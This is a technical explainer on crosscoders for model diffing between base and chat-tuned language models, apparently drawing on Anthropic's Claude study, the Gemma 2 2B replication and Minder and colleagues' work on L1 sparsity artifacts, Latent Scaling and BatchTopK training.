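Even an accurate base SAE can't show whether chat tuning created a concept, because it describes every chat activation as a sum of directions it learned from the base model. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton et al., October 2024) introduced the crosscoder, a kind of SAE that learns from several sets of activations together. Within a week, other researchers had trained one on Gemma 2 2B.

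Model diffing means comparing a fine-tuned model with the model it started from to see what changed inside. The name comes from software, where a reviewer reads only the lines that differ between two versions of a program.

### What a base SAE leaves out

Suppose each activation has two numbers and the base SAE has one latent, with direction (1, 0). Chat tuning adds a concept along (0, 1), so on some token the base activation is (3, 0) and the chat activation is (3, 2). The SAE reconstructs both as (3, 0), which leaves the new concept in the reconstruction error, (0, 2). A real SAE's error on a token combines everything the SAE fails to reconstruct, including many things the base model already had. A researcher would see the error rise in the chat model without learning which concept was responsible.

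A larger dictionary can be more misleading. For example, the base SAE could have a second latent with direction (0.6, 0.8) and a threshold of 2.5. Its raw value would be 1.8 on the base activation and 3.4 on the chat activation, so it would fire only in the chat model. The new concept would then appear under the label the researcher gave that latent in the base model.

Training a second SAE on the chat model would provide a latent for the new concept, but the researcher would still have to find which of its thousands of latents were new. SAE training is partly random, so two SAEs can divide up the same concepts differently. Lindsey and colleagues raise this problem for SAEs trained on different layers of one model, where matching latents after training is possible in theory but difficult in practice. A crosscoder instead matches latents during training.

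Lindsey and colleagues think base SAEs can still be useful for model diffing. A base SAE can show the chat model using an old concept in a new context, whereas a crosscoder is used to find concepts that only one model has. They suspect that crosscoders have the advantage when fine-tuning uses more compute relative to pretraining, but they didn't test this.

### One training step

Both models read the same text. At the chosen layer, each token gives two activations, x_base and x_chat. The encoder combines them into a single list of latent strengths:

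f = ReLU(E_base x_base + E_chat x_chat + b_enc)

E_base and E_chat are the encoder's weights for the two models. Two decoders then turn the same list into two reconstructions:

x̂_base = b_base + f₁u₁ + f₂u₂ + …

x̂_chat = b_chat + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + …

Here uᵢ is latent i's direction in the base model, vᵢ is its direction in the chat model, and b_base and b_chat are constant offsets. Training adjusts all the weights to reduce the sum of the two reconstruction errors and a sparsity penalty. Only the penalty differs from that of an ordinary SAE trained on the two activations joined end to end, which for Gemma 2 2B form a vector of 4,608 numbers.

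Both decoders use the same strengths, so a latent fires on the same tokens in both models, but its two directions can differ in angle and length. Both directions need a nonzero length if the concept matters in both models. If the concept is absent from the base model, the best length for uᵢ is zero, because any other length would add error to the base reconstruction.

In the two-number example, a crosscoder could have one latent with u₁ = v₁ = (1, 0) and a separate latent for the new concept, with u₂ = (0, 0) and v₂ = (0, 1). If the encoder gives strengths of 3 and 1.5, the reconstructions are (3, 0) for the base model and (3, 1.5) for the chat model, with squared errors of 0 and 0.25.

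Sharing activation strengths between the models causes a problem when tuning gives an old concept a new use. Suppose both models represent refusal in the same direction, but the chat model activates it on many more requests. A single latent can't be on in the chat model and off in the base model, so the crosscoder may need an extra latent for those requests, whose decoder vector is nonzero only for the chat model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) list this among the limitations of their work on Gemma 2 2B in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*. With this architecture, they cannot tell a new concept from an existing one that now fires on different inputs. If Galichin and colleagues are right about feature drift, most of what tuning does is change when existing concepts fire.

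### The L1 loss and why it sums two lengths

Lindsey and colleagues trained their crosscoders to minimise

‖x_base − x̂_base‖² + ‖x_chat − x̂_chat‖² + λ[f₁(‖u₁‖ + ‖v₁‖) + f₂(‖u₂‖ + ‖v₂‖) + …]

A crosscoder can't keep its decoder directions at length 1, as early SAEs did, because their lengths indicate which model uses a latent. The penalty multiplies each strength fᵢ by the sum of its decoder lengths, so halving fᵢ and doubling both directions leaves the penalty unchanged, and the lengths don't need to be fixed. With λ = 0.1, the example above has a penalty of 0.1 × [3 × (1 + 1) + 1.5 × (0 + 1)], or 0.75, and a total loss of 1.

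An ordinary SAE on the joined activations would treat uᵢ and vᵢ as a single vector and penalise its length, √(‖uᵢ‖² + ‖vᵢ‖²). The table shows the penalty under each rule, before multiplying by λ, when every latent has a strength of 1.

| Latents | Sum of the two lengths | Joint length |
|---|---|---|
| One latent with lengths 1 and 1 | 2 | 1.41 |
| Two latents, each with length 1 in a different model | 2 | 2 |
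| One latent with lengths 0.05 (base) and 1 (chat) | 1.05 | 1.001 |
| One latent with lengths 0 (base) and 1 (chat) | 1 | 1 |

Under joint length, the penalty for representing a concept from both models is nearly 30% lower with one shared latent than with two separate ones, while under the sum it is the same. The sum also penalizes small leftover lengths much more. Cutting the base length from 0.05 to zero lowers the penalty by 0.05 under the sum, about forty times as much as under joint length. Under the sum, a base direction that does little to reduce the reconstruction error therefore tends to disappear, leaving a chat-only latent.

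Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that the joint-length penalty gives a better trade-off between reconstruction error and L0. But they used the sum in all their experiments because they wanted to find model-specific latents and to compare the loss with that of separate SAEs. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, 2025) reports that model-specific latents don't appear with the joint-length penalty.

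The loss also favours shared latents in one respect. A shared latent is penalised in both models, but it also reduces the error in both, so it makes better use of a limited dictionary. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tested this with artificial data in which they knew the true number of concepts. Shared and model-specific latents fired about equally often when the crosscoder had 4,096 latents for 450 concepts, but model-specific latents fired more often when it had 1,024 latents for 700 concepts. They attribute this to model-specific latents having to encode more information to justify using space in the dictionary. In crosscoders trained on Claude models, model-specific latents fired roughly ten times as often as shared ones, and many fired on unrelated kinds of text.

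### The relative norm difference

After training, a researcher can sort latents by comparing their two decoder lengths. Minder and colleagues use the relative norm difference:

½ × [1 + (‖vᵢ‖ − ‖uᵢ‖) ÷ max(‖vᵢ‖, ‖uᵢ‖)]

The score is 0 if the latent's length is zero in the chat model, 0.5 if its lengths in the two models are equal, and 1 if its length is zero in the base model. For a latent with a chat length of 1.0 and a base length of 0.05, the score is ½ × (1 + 0.95 ÷ 1.0), or 0.975.

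Minder and colleagues call a latent chat-only if it scores at least 0.9, shared if it scores from 0.4 to 0.6, and base-only if it scores at most 0.1. A chat-only latent can therefore have a base direction up to a fifth as long as its chat direction. For a shared latent, the shorter direction is at least 80% as long as the longer one. Latents with other scores belong to none of these groups.

Some researchers use a simpler ratio, ‖vᵢ‖ ÷ (‖uᵢ‖ + ‖vᵢ‖), which gives 0.952 for the same latent. The two formulas agree at 0, 0.5 and 1 but not in between. A cutoff of 0.9 is stricter with the ratio, because the base direction can be at most a ninth as long as the chat direction. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), which proposes a different training loss for narrow fine-tuning, puts the base length in the numerator, so a score near 1 means the latent belongs to the base model.

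### Claude 3 Sonnet

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic first tried model diffing on the company's Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained a crosscoder with 1 million latents on the middle layer of the base and fine-tuned versions. The latents fell into three clear groups by decoder length. Each model had 4,000 to 5,000 latents specific to it, and nearly all the rest were shared.

The two directions of a shared latent almost always pointed the same way, though in a few thousand cases they were nearly unrelated or even opposed. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned model uses those concepts in a new way but didn't investigate further.

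Some of the base-specific latents represented conversations between a person and an assistant unlike those Claude was trained to have. One fired on conversations with a smartphone assistant. But these examples were hand-picked, and most of the model-specific latents weren't immediately interpretable. Lindsey and colleagues presented the work as a preliminary research note.

### The Gemma 2 2B replication

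Anthropic doesn't release Claude's weights, so outsiders couldn't check the result on the same model. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues repeated the experiment on Gemma 2 2B in *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* (2024), and published their crosscoder and its code. The crosscoder has 16,384 latents and reads the residual stream as it enters layer 14 of 26. They trained it on 400 million tokens, half from the Pile and half from LMSYS-Chat-1M.

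Their code, *crosscoder model diff replication*, runs both models on the same sequences of 1,024 tokens and drops the first position. It then rescales each model's activations separately so that their average length is about 48, the square root of 2,304. Without this step, a model with longer activations would need longer decoder directions for the same concepts, so shared latents would seem more specific to that model. Minder and colleagues saw such a shift towards the chat model in their own crosscoders and attribute it to the chat model's larger activations. The code then shuffles the pairs of activations and trains on 4,096 pairs at a time for about 98,000 steps.

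The table gives the crosscoder's accuracy on the same mix of web text and chats. An average of 81 latents fired on each token.

| Model | Explained variance | Delta loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 77.90% | 0.488 | 95.43% |
| Chat | 77.56% | 0.453 | 95.67% |

The crosscoder reconstructs the two models' activations about equally well, so a difference in overall accuracy is unlikely to explain why some latents belong to only one model. But neither reconstruction is very faithful. A delta loss of 0.453 lowers the geometric mean probability of the correct token by about 36%. The base SAEs that Yeo and colleagues tested raised the same chat model's loss on the Pile by less, though that text doesn't include chats. Kissane and colleagues consider the crosscoder good enough for research but see substantial room for improvement. They hadn't systematically tuned its settings, and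 there were no other public crosscoders to compare it with.

#### Three groups of latents

Like the Claude crosscoder, this one produced three groups of latents. Most had similar lengths in both models. About 225 (roughly 1.4% of the dictionary) were specific to the chat model, meaning their length was mainly in the chat decoder, and about 60 (roughly 0.4%) were likewise specific to the base model.

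Kissane and colleagues couldn't explain why so many more latents were specific to the chat model than to the base model. The imbalance could come from Gemma 2 2B itself or from their training setup. In Claude models, by contrast, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues consistently found almost equal numbers on the two sides. When they removed chats from their training data, the number of model-specific latents fell by about 20%, but the two sides stayed about equal. With artificial data, the numbers on each side followed the true proportions. They concluded that the symmetry probably came from their particular models or training setup, since neither the Gemma replication nor the artificial data showed it. One crosscoder, with an unexplained disagreement between model families, isn't enough to show that tuning gave Gemma about four times as many concepts as it removed.

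The shared latents give firmer evidence. Kissane and colleagues compared the two directions of each latent whose ratio was between 0.3 and 0.7, and found that the vast majority were highly aligned. The setup didn't guarantee this, because the code starts each latent with two independent random directions, which in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity within a few hundredths of zero. The alignment therefore emerged during training, which suggests that most shared concepts have similar directions in both models. This helps explain why base SAEs transfer to the chat model, and it counts against the idea that tuning substantially rotated most of the old directions. As in Claude, a few latents had very low or negative similarity.

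#### What the example latents respond to

Kissane and colleagues looked at a handful of latents and picked out the most interesting. For each latent, they read the text that activated it most strongly in a sample of 1 million tokens.

- Latent 15 is shared. It seems to fire at the end of an acronym in parentheses, and it makes a closing parenthesis more likely in both models.
- Latent 2325 belongs to the chat model. It seems to fire at the end of an instruction, often just before the assistant starts to answer.
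- Latent 12698 belongs to the base model. It seems to fire when the assistant begins its response.

The shared latents were generally easier to interpret, much like those of an ordinary SAE, while the base-specific ones were often hard to understand at a glance. Kissane and colleagues suggest that tuning may have to replace the base model's outdated representations of user and assistant. Latents 12698 and 2325 fit this idea because they fire at almost the same point in a conversation.

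A latent can also be base-specific for other reasons. One commenter on the replication pointed out that tuning could make a concept active on every token. The crosscoder could then include it in the chat model's constant offset, b_chat, which the loss doesn't penalise. Tuning would seem to have removed the concept, even though it was always active in the chat model.

#### Plain text instead of Gemma's template

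A crosscoder requires both models to process the same tokens, but only the chat model had learned a chat format. Gemma's official template often broke the 2B base model, as it had the 9B one. Using the template for the chat model alone would have given the two models different tokens before the text. Kissane and colleagues therefore wrote "User:" before each instruction and "Assistant:" before each answer, as ordinary text, for both models.

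This made the comparison fairer to the base model but less representative of how the chat model is normally used. The crosscoder also never trained on the template's special tokens in this data. Kissane and colleagues weren't sure this choice was principled, because they suspected some chat-specific concepts fire mostly on those tokens. If so, the 225 chat-side latents would leave out some of what tuning added.

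### Reading zero length as a new concept

When Lindsey and colleagues set up the Claude experiment, they wrote that model-specific latents would indicate "features learned, or forgotten, during finetuning". On that view, a latent with no length in the base decoder is a concept that tuning created, and the Gemma crosscoder had about 225 such latents. Kissane and colleagues more cautiously suggested that model-specific latents might help researchers locate the parts of the model that tuning had meaningfully changed, and they called for closer study of these latents.

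*Using Crosscoders for Diffing Base and Instruction-Tuned Language Models*, a second comparison of the two Gemma models, followed in November 2024. It was a project from MATS, a research training programme, and used layer 13 activations on text from LMSYS-Chat-1M and FineWeb, a collection of web pages. It reports highly interpretable chat-specific latents, which were not identified by decoder length alone. For each latent, the researchers fitted a multiplier that showed how much the latent could contribute to reconstructing the base activations, and took minus its logarithm as a "base uselessness" score. Latents that scored above 4 (a multiplier below about 0.02, if the logarithm is natural) seemed very interpretable.

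The extra check was worth making because the L1 loss can shrink a latent's base decoder vector to zero even when its concept is present in the base model, as Minder and colleagues later showed.

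## False chat-only latents and the test that exposes them

Treating chat-only latents as new concepts assumes that a latent with no base direction represents something the base model lacks. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found two ways the L1 loss breaks this assumption. They had suspected a problem partly because relatively few of the chat-only latents in their own L1 crosscoder were interpretable. Their paper, *Robustly identifying concepts introduced during chat fine-tuning using crosscoders*, later appeared at NeurIPS as *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts*.

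### Complete shrinkage

In an ordinary SAE, the L1 penalty causes the shrinkage that Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues described. In a crosscoder, the penalty also acts on each latent's two decoder lengths and can push the shorter one to zero, which Minder and colleagues call complete shrinkage. They describe it in words, but it is easy to derive for a single latent.

Suppose the latent fires with a fixed strength f whenever its concept is present. Let a be the concept's true strength in one model, so that the concept adds a vector of length af to that model's activation. If the decoder direction points the right way and has length b, the part of the loss that depends on b is

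(a − b)²f² + λfb

The first term is the squared error and the second is the penalty. The derivative with respect to b is −2(a − b)f² + λf, which is zero at b = a − λ/(2f). A length can't be negative, so

b = max(0, a − λ/(2f))

With f = 2 and λ = 1, the penalty subtracts 0.25 from every decoder length. A concept with a strength of 1.0 in the chat model and 0.2 in the base model then has decoder lengths of 0.75 and 0. Its relative norm difference is 1, the same as if the concept were absent from the base model. The table shows the results for other base strengths when the chat strength is 1.0.

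| True base strength | Base length after training | Score from true strengths | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

The concept in the last row would narrowly have counted as chat-only anyway, since its true score is 0.9. The concept in the row above changes category because subtracting the same amount from both lengths raises its score from 0.8 to 0.9, even though the base model uses it at 40% of the chat model's strength.

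Firing the latent more strongly doesn't prevent this. Multiplying the condition a ≤ λ/(2f) by f gives af ≤ λ/2, so the base direction vanishes whenever the concept's contribution to the base activation has length λ/2 or less. Doubling f and halving the directions leaves that contribution unchanged. In the example, the concept contributes 2 to the chat activation but 0.4 to the base activation, which is below the limit of 0.5.

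This derivation uses squared errors, as in the loss that Lindsey and colleagues used. Minder and colleagues write their own L1 loss with the length of each error, not its square:

½‖x_base − x̂_base‖ + ½‖x_chat − x̂_chat‖ + μ[f₁(‖u₁‖ + ‖v₁‖) + f₂(‖u₂‖ + ‖v₂‖) + …]

With this loss, the limit depends on the crosscoder's other errors. Let E be the length of the rest of the base error on a typical token, at right angles to the concept. For small μ, the base direction vanishes when the concept's contribution is below about 2μE. Minder and colleagues finished training with μ = 0.041, which puts the limit at roughly 8% of E. Complete shrinkage should therefore mostly affect concepts that contribute little to the base model.

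A concept that is much weaker in the chat model can likewise lose its chat direction and appear base-only, as if tuning had removed it. Minder and colleagues tested only the chat-only latents, so the base-only group may also include false ones.

### Latent decoupling

The L1 loss can also misclassify a concept that is equally strong in both models. A single latent j can represent such a concept, firing with strength α and having direction uⱼ in the base model and vⱼ in the chat model. Two latents, p and q, could replace it by firing on the same tokens with the same strength, where p has only the base direction uⱼ and q has only the chat direction vⱼ.

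Neither reconstruction changes, because p still adds αuⱼ to the base model and q still adds αvⱼ to the chat model. The penalty doesn't change either:

α(‖uⱼ‖ + ‖vⱼ‖) = α(‖uⱼ‖ + 0) + α(0 + ‖vⱼ‖)

The two solutions have the same loss, so the loss doesn't prevent the crosscoder from splitting the concept. If it does, a researcher sorting latents by decoder length would conclude that tuning had removed one concept (p) and added another (q), even though tuning had changed nothing. Minder and colleagues call this latent decoupling.

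In this simple case, the split takes up an extra place in the dictionary, so a crosscoder that is short of latents has some reason to avoid it. The reverse is true when a concept fires on overlapping but different text in the two models. Suppose both models represent refusal along the same direction of length 1. On one token the direction is active in both models, on a second only in the chat model, and on a third only in the base model. The clearest description uses three latents:

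- a shared latent that fires on the first token
- a chat-only latent that fires on the second
- a base-only latent that fires on the third

If latents always fire with a strength of 1, the penalties on the three tokens are 2, 1 and 1. Two latents can give the same penalties and equally good reconstructions if a chat-only latent fires on the first and second tokens and a base-only latent fires on the first and third. This version uses one fewer latent, so a crosscoder with limited space should tend to learn it. But the feature that the chat-only latent represents is absent from the base model on only half of the tokens where the latent fires.

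A concept can be decoupled whether one base latent matches it or several reconstruct it together. The chat-only latent will look equally new in either case.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues saw something similar in artificial data, where they gave each concept its own probability of appearing in both models at once. Concepts that rarely appeared together became model-specific latents, in equal numbers for each model. The researchers suggest that this partly explains why their Claude crosscoders had almost as many base-specific latents as chat-specific ones. Decoupling would produce this symmetry because each clean split creates one latent for each model. For example, the base model may have a concept for an assistant refusing, while the tuned model's version also depends on what the user asked.

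### Measuring a latent's presence in both models

After complete shrinkage, the concept is still in the base activation but no longer in the base reconstruction, so it ends up in the reconstruction error. After decoupling, other latents put the concept in the base reconstruction. Minder and colleagues developed Latent Scaling to test for the concept in both places.

Latent Scaling adapts an idea that Wright and Sharkey (2024) used in *Addressing feature suppression in SAEs* to repair shrinkage in ordinary SAEs. They trained an SAE as usual, multiplied each latent's strength by an adjustable factor, and tuned those factors without the sparsity penalty, freezing parts of the SAE to keep its sparse structure. Latent Scaling also fits a multiplier for each latent, but uses it only as a measurement and leaves the crosscoder unchanged.

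For the latent under test, let f_t be its strength on token t and v its chat direction. Choose a target vector y_t for each token, such as the base model's reconstruction error. Then find the number β that makes βf_t v match the targets as closely as possible:

minimise the sum over tokens of ‖βf_t v − y_t‖²

Expanding the square gives

β²‖v‖² Σf_t² − 2β Σf_t(v·y_t) + Σ‖y_t‖²

Here v·y_t is the dot product, which is large when the target points along v. Setting the derivative with respect to β to zero gives the closed form:

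β = Σf_t(v·y_t) ÷ (‖v‖² Σf_t²)

So β needs no iterative training, only running totals over a large sample of tokens. Minder and colleagues illustrate its meaning with a latent that either fires at strength 1 or doesn't fire, and a direction of length 1. If the target contains either an amount α of the concept or none of it, then

β = α × the share of the latent's firings on which the target contains the concept

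A low β can therefore mean that the concept is weak in the target, or that it is rarely present when the latent fires. Tokens where the latent is inactive don't affect β.

The next step is to compute β for both models, using the chat direction v for both, and divide the base value by the chat value. A ratio near 0 means the latent's direction is nearly absent from the base target, and a ratio near 1 means it is about as strong there as in the chat target.

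Minder and colleagues do this for two kinds of target. The error ratio uses what remains of each activation when the reconstruction leaves out the latent under test. For latent j, the targets are

y_base = x_base − (b_base + sum of f_k u_k over every latent k except j)

y_chat = x_chat − (b_chat + sum of f_k v_k over every latent k except j)

The published formulas are missing brackets, so the constants appear to be added, which can't be what was intended. Leaving out latent j matters mainly in the chat model, where its contribution would otherwise remove most of the concept from the error and bring the ratio's denominator close to zero. For the base model, the calculation amounts to giving the latent its chat direction in place of the missing base direction, then adjusting a single number to reduce the base error.

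The reconstruction ratio uses the full reconstructions, x̂_base and x̂_chat, as targets.

### The two faults in numbers

In the shrinkage example, the latent has a strength of 2 and a chat direction of length 0.75, so f_t v has length 1.5. If no other latent represents the concept, removing this latent from the reconstruction leaves 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 of the concept in the base error and 1.0 × 2 = 2 in the chat error.

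- The base coefficient is 0.4 ÷ 1.5, or about 0.27.
- The chat coefficient is 2 ÷ 1.5, or about 1.33.
- The error ratio is 0.27 ÷ 1.33 = 0.2, which is the true ratio of the concept's strengths.

The chat coefficient is above 1 because the penalty shortened the chat direction too. Dividing the two coefficients cancels out this shortening. The reconstruction ratio is 0 because the base reconstruction contains none of the concept.

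In the decoupling example, latent q is being tested. Latent p has the same direction in the base model and reconstructs the concept there, so the base error contains nothing along that direction and the error ratio is 0. Both reconstructions contain the concept at full strength, so the reconstruction ratio is 1.

| Latent under test | Error ratio | Reconstruction ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Shared, equally strong in both models | 1 | 1 |
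| Chat-only through complete shrinkage (strengths 1.0 and 0.2) | 0.2 | 0 |
| Chat-only through decoupling, firing on the same tokens as its base twin | 0 | 1 |
| Chat-only through decoupling, with the base twin active on half of its tokens | 0 | 0.5 |
| Absent from the base model | 0 | 0 |

A single ratio for the whole activation would show that the base model contains the concept, but not which fault had hidden it.

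Real reconstruction ratios are rarely this clean, because other latents fire at the same time and their directions aren't exactly perpendicular to v. Suppose a new concept always appears with an old one, both at strength 1, and their directions have a cosine similarity of 0.3. The base reconstruction then has a component of 0.3 along the new direction and the chat reconstruction has one of 1.3, so the ratio is 0.23 even though the base model lacks the new concept. Minder and colleagues therefore expect even genuine chat-specific latents to have ratios above zero.

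The test can also pass a latent whose concept isn't new. It measures only along the chat direction, so if tuning had rotated a concept's direction by 90 degrees, both ratios would be 0. Large rotations seem rare, since 90% of the shared latents in the L1 crosscoder had base and chat directions with a cosine similarity above 0.9. A bigger limitation is that the test uses only tokens where the latent fires, so it can pass an old concept that tuning has extended to new inputs. In the three-latent description of refusal above, both ratios of the chat-only latent are 0.

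### Choosing the thresholds

Minder and colleagues call a chat-only latent chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. They don't derive either threshold, but they calibrate the ratios by computing them for shared latents, which should score high on both. If a chat-only latent has a reconstruction ratio typical of shared latents, other base latents probably represent the same concept.

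The error threshold can be read as a test of whether a latent would still count as chat-only if the penalty hadn't shortened its base direction, though Minder and colleagues don't give this as their reason for choosing it. A latent whose true base strength is a fifth of its chat strength has a relative norm difference of 0.9, the cutoff for chat-only latents. If no other latent represents the concept, the latent's error ratio is 0.2, which is the error threshold.

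The reconstruction threshold is harder to justify. In the simplest case, a ratio just under 0.5 means that the base model had the concept on nearly half of the tokens where the latent fired. Such a latent passes, though few people would call its concept new. Overlap with unrelated latents could also push the ratio for a genuinely new concept above 0.5. The threshold is best seen as a way to sort latents into more and less suspicious groups.

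### The L1 crosscoder at layer 13

To see how often these faults occur, Minder and colleagues trained their own L1 crosscoder on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. It reads the output of layer 13 and has 73,728 latents, about 101 of which fire on an average token. Training made two passes over 100 million tokens of web text and 100 million tokens of chats formatted with Gemma's chat template. On held-out text, the crosscoder explained 83.6% of the variance in the base model and 84.9% in the chat model. These figures are about six or seven points higher than the October 2024 crosscoder's, though the two tests used different text.

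By decoder length, 3,176 latents (4.3%) were chat-only, 1,437 were base-only and 53,569 were shared. A crosscoder trained with a different rule, BatchTopK, had only 134 chat-only latents.

Minder and colleagues then calculated both ratios for each of the 3,176 chat-only latents on 50 million tokens of web and chat text. Most of the latents failed the thresholds. They show the number that passed only in a plot, but they do state how many latents had both ratios below a common cutoff.

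| Cutoff for both ratios | Latents below it | Share of the 3,176 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13 | 0.4% |
| 0.4 | 201 | 6.3% |
| 0.6 | 982 | 30.9% |
| 0.8 | 2,970 | 93.5% |

Any latent that meets the actual thresholds of 0.2 for the error ratio and 0.5 for the reconstruction ratio also has both ratios below 0.6, so at most 31% of the chat-only latents could have passed. The paper's list of example latents gives a tighter limit. When the chat-only latents are ranked by error ratio, smallest first, the 404th has a ratio of 0.197. Only about 13% can therefore have passed the error threshold, and the reconstruction threshold could only lower that share.

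Most latents count as false at a cutoff of 0.6 but as genuine at 0.8. At 0.6, the study counts 2,132 latents (67.1%) as false because of their reconstruction ratios. Error ratios reached only about 0.5, so almost all failures at this cutoff come from reconstruction ratios, where decoupling and accidental overlap are hard to tell apart.

The comparison with shared latents doesn't require a fixed cutoff, and it gives a lower figure. Of the chat-only latents, 18% had reconstruction ratios within the range that covers the middle 95% of shared latents, and 3.5% were within the range that covers the middle half. If chat-only latents were no different from shared ones, these figures would be 95% and 50%. So for roughly one in six chat-only latents, the base reconstruction contains the direction about as strongly as it would for a shared latent. For most of the others, the direction is present in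 the base model but weaker.

The counts show that the L1 crosscoder's clear separation of latents into three groups is misleading, but not that two thirds of the chat-only latents are really shared concepts. The decoder lengths suggest that the base model either has a concept or lacks it, while the ratios show that many chat-only latents are partly present in the base model. The loss makes the division look clean by pushing small base lengths to zero and allowing shared concepts to split.

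To check the ratios, Minder and colleagues also measured how much each latent's fitted multiplier reduced the squared error in each model, then divided the base reduction by the chat reduction. The results correlated strongly with the original ratios. They excluded latents with negative base coefficients (46 for reconstruction and one for error), which tended to fire weakly and barely improved the reconstruction.

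### Why a stricter length cutoff doesn't help

Accepting only latents with a relative norm difference very close to 1 doesn't remove the false ones, because complete shrinkage and decoupling can each produce a base length of exactly zero. Minder and colleagues looked up the ranks by relative norm difference of the 100 chat-only latents with the lowest error ratios, and the two orderings had little in common.

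A stricter cutoff would lose a few of the latents they examined by hand. One fires when a user asks for information the model can't have, and another fires on questions about Gemma itself. Both pass the thresholds comfortably, with error ratios of 0.043 and 0.055 and reconstruction ratios of 0.243 and 0.276. But the two rank only 2,598th and 2,686th out of 3,176 by relative norm difference, so keeping only the top thousand would have discarded both.

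A latent that fails the test can still be meaningful. The latent with the error ratio of 0.197 fires on sensitive subjects that call for a balanced answer, such as war, but not on a similar question about flowers. Its reconstruction ratio of 0.59 is over the threshold, so its concept is probably present to some extent in the base model, but it may still be useful for understanding the chat model.

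How often a latent fires is a better warning sign than its decoder length. In the L1 crosscoder, latents that fired more often tended to have higher error and reconstruction ratios (rank correlations of 0.83 and 0.46, respectively). This pattern may be related to the high firing rates of model-specific latents in Claude crosscoders. A latent that fires in many contexts is more likely to fire in some that the base model also represents.

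### Duplicate base-only and chat-only latents

Decoupling should produce pairs of latents, one in each model, that point the same way. To find them, Minder and colleagues compared the chat direction of every chat-only latent with the base direction of every base-only latent. They found 109 pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.9, which unrelated directions would almost never reach.

They then measured how often the two latents in each pair were active together. They counted a latent as highly active when it exceeded 70% of the pair's maximum activation. The divergence score is the share of these high activations on which the other latent stayed below 30% of the maximum. It is 0 if the other latent never stayed below 30% and 1 if it always did.

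About 60% of the pairs fired mainly in different contexts, and some almost never fired together. Other pairs overlapped substantially, which is direct evidence of decoupling because the crosscoder used two latents on tokens where one shared latent would have been enough.

For pairs that never overlap, the crosscoder correctly shows that the base model doesn't use the direction where the chat-only latent fires, so merging the pair would hide a real difference. But the chat-only latent doesn't represent a new concept, because the base model uses the same direction elsewhere, as Galichin and colleagues' feature drift account would predict. Such a latent can pass Latent Scaling, so it is useful to also compare its direction with those of the base-only latents.

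Only 3.4% of the chat-only latents belong to one of these pairs, far fewer than fail the ratio thresholds. Near-exact duplicates therefore explain only a small part of the high reconstruction ratios. The rest must come from less similar base latents, several latents acting together, or overlap with unrelated concepts. The pair count is a lower bound on decoupling, because the 0.9 cutoff excludes latents that are only partly similar to a chat-only one.

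### The October 2024 crosscoder

Minder and colleagues applied the same test to the public crosscoder that Kissane and colleagues had trained on the same two models at the same layer. By relative norm difference, 265 of its latents are chat-only, 98 are base-only, 14,652 are shared and 1,369 are others. Kissane and colleagues had counted somewhat fewer chat-only and base-only latents with their own measure of relative length.

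The overlap was almost the same as in the larger crosscoder. Of the 265 chat-only latents, 17.7% (about 47) had reconstruction ratios within the middle 95% of the shared range, but only 1.1% (about 3) were within the middle half. Error ratios were even higher than in the larger crosscoder, which suggests more complete shrinkage. But some chat-only latents had low ratios on both measures, so the original finding wasn't entirely an artefact.

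This makes it unlikely that the faults come from a coding error by one team or an unlucky training run. The two crosscoders differ in size, training text and treatment of the chat template, but both used the L1 loss. Minder and colleagues suggest that the earlier crosscoder found fewer chat-only latents because it had a smaller dictionary and was trained without the template, since many of the chat-only latents in their own crosscoder fire mainly on template tokens. Leaving out the template may also have removed some of the best candidates for genuinely new concepts.

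### Other models and narrower fine-tuning

The same pattern appears outside Gemma's base and chat models. Minder and colleagues trained L1 crosscoders on two pairs of Llama models and on two pairs in which the starting model had already been fine-tuned. One of the latter pairs includes Meditron3, a medical version of Gemma 2 2B chat. The other includes Nemotron, a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model that its developers trained further with reinforcement learning. The table counts latents as false if they look specific to the tuned model but have a ratio above 0.6.

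| Models compared | Latents that look specific to the tuned model | False at the 0.6 cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67.1%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (49.5%) |
| Llama-3.2-1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58.1%) |
| Gemma 2 2B chat and Meditron3 | 246 | 235 (95.5%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and Nemotron | 59 | 58 (98.3%) |

The share of false latents is highest where tuning was narrowest. That makes sense if narrow tuning adds few new concepts while the L1 loss keeps shrinking and splitting old ones. Both figures depend on the 0.6 cutoff, but the contrast with chat tuning is large. Someone using an L1 crosscoder to find what medical training added to Gemma would have 246 latents to inspect, and only 11 would pass even this lenient test.

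## Changes to crosscoder training that reduce false findings

Shrinkage and decoupling both come from the L1 penalty, which increases with decoder length and is the same whether one latent or two represent a concept. Minder and colleagues therefore dropped the penalty and instead limited how many latents can fire, using BatchTopK, a rule that already existed for ordinary SAEs.

### Ranking latents across a batch

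The encoder computes each latent's strength f as before. The crosscoder then gives every latent a score on every token:

score = f(‖u‖ + ‖v‖)

This is the quantity that the L1 penalty adds up, but here it only ranks latents. In a batch of n tokens, the n × k highest scores survive, and every other strength becomes zero. The loss contains the two models' reconstruction errors and no penalty on strength or length. (A small extra term trains latents that have stopped firing to predict what the others miss.)

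Suppose a batch has two tokens and k is 2, so the four highest scores across the batch are kept. If the scores are 9, 7, 5 and 1 on the first token and 6, 2 and 1 on the second, the four kept are 9, 7, 6 and 5. The first token gets three latents and the second gets one, so a complicated token can use more latents than a simple one.

If used after training, this rule would make a token's latents depend on the other tokens in the batch. Minder and colleagues replace it with a fixed threshold, which they compute by averaging the lowest surviving score from each training batch. A latent then fires whenever its score exceeds the threshold, and about k latents fire on an average token.

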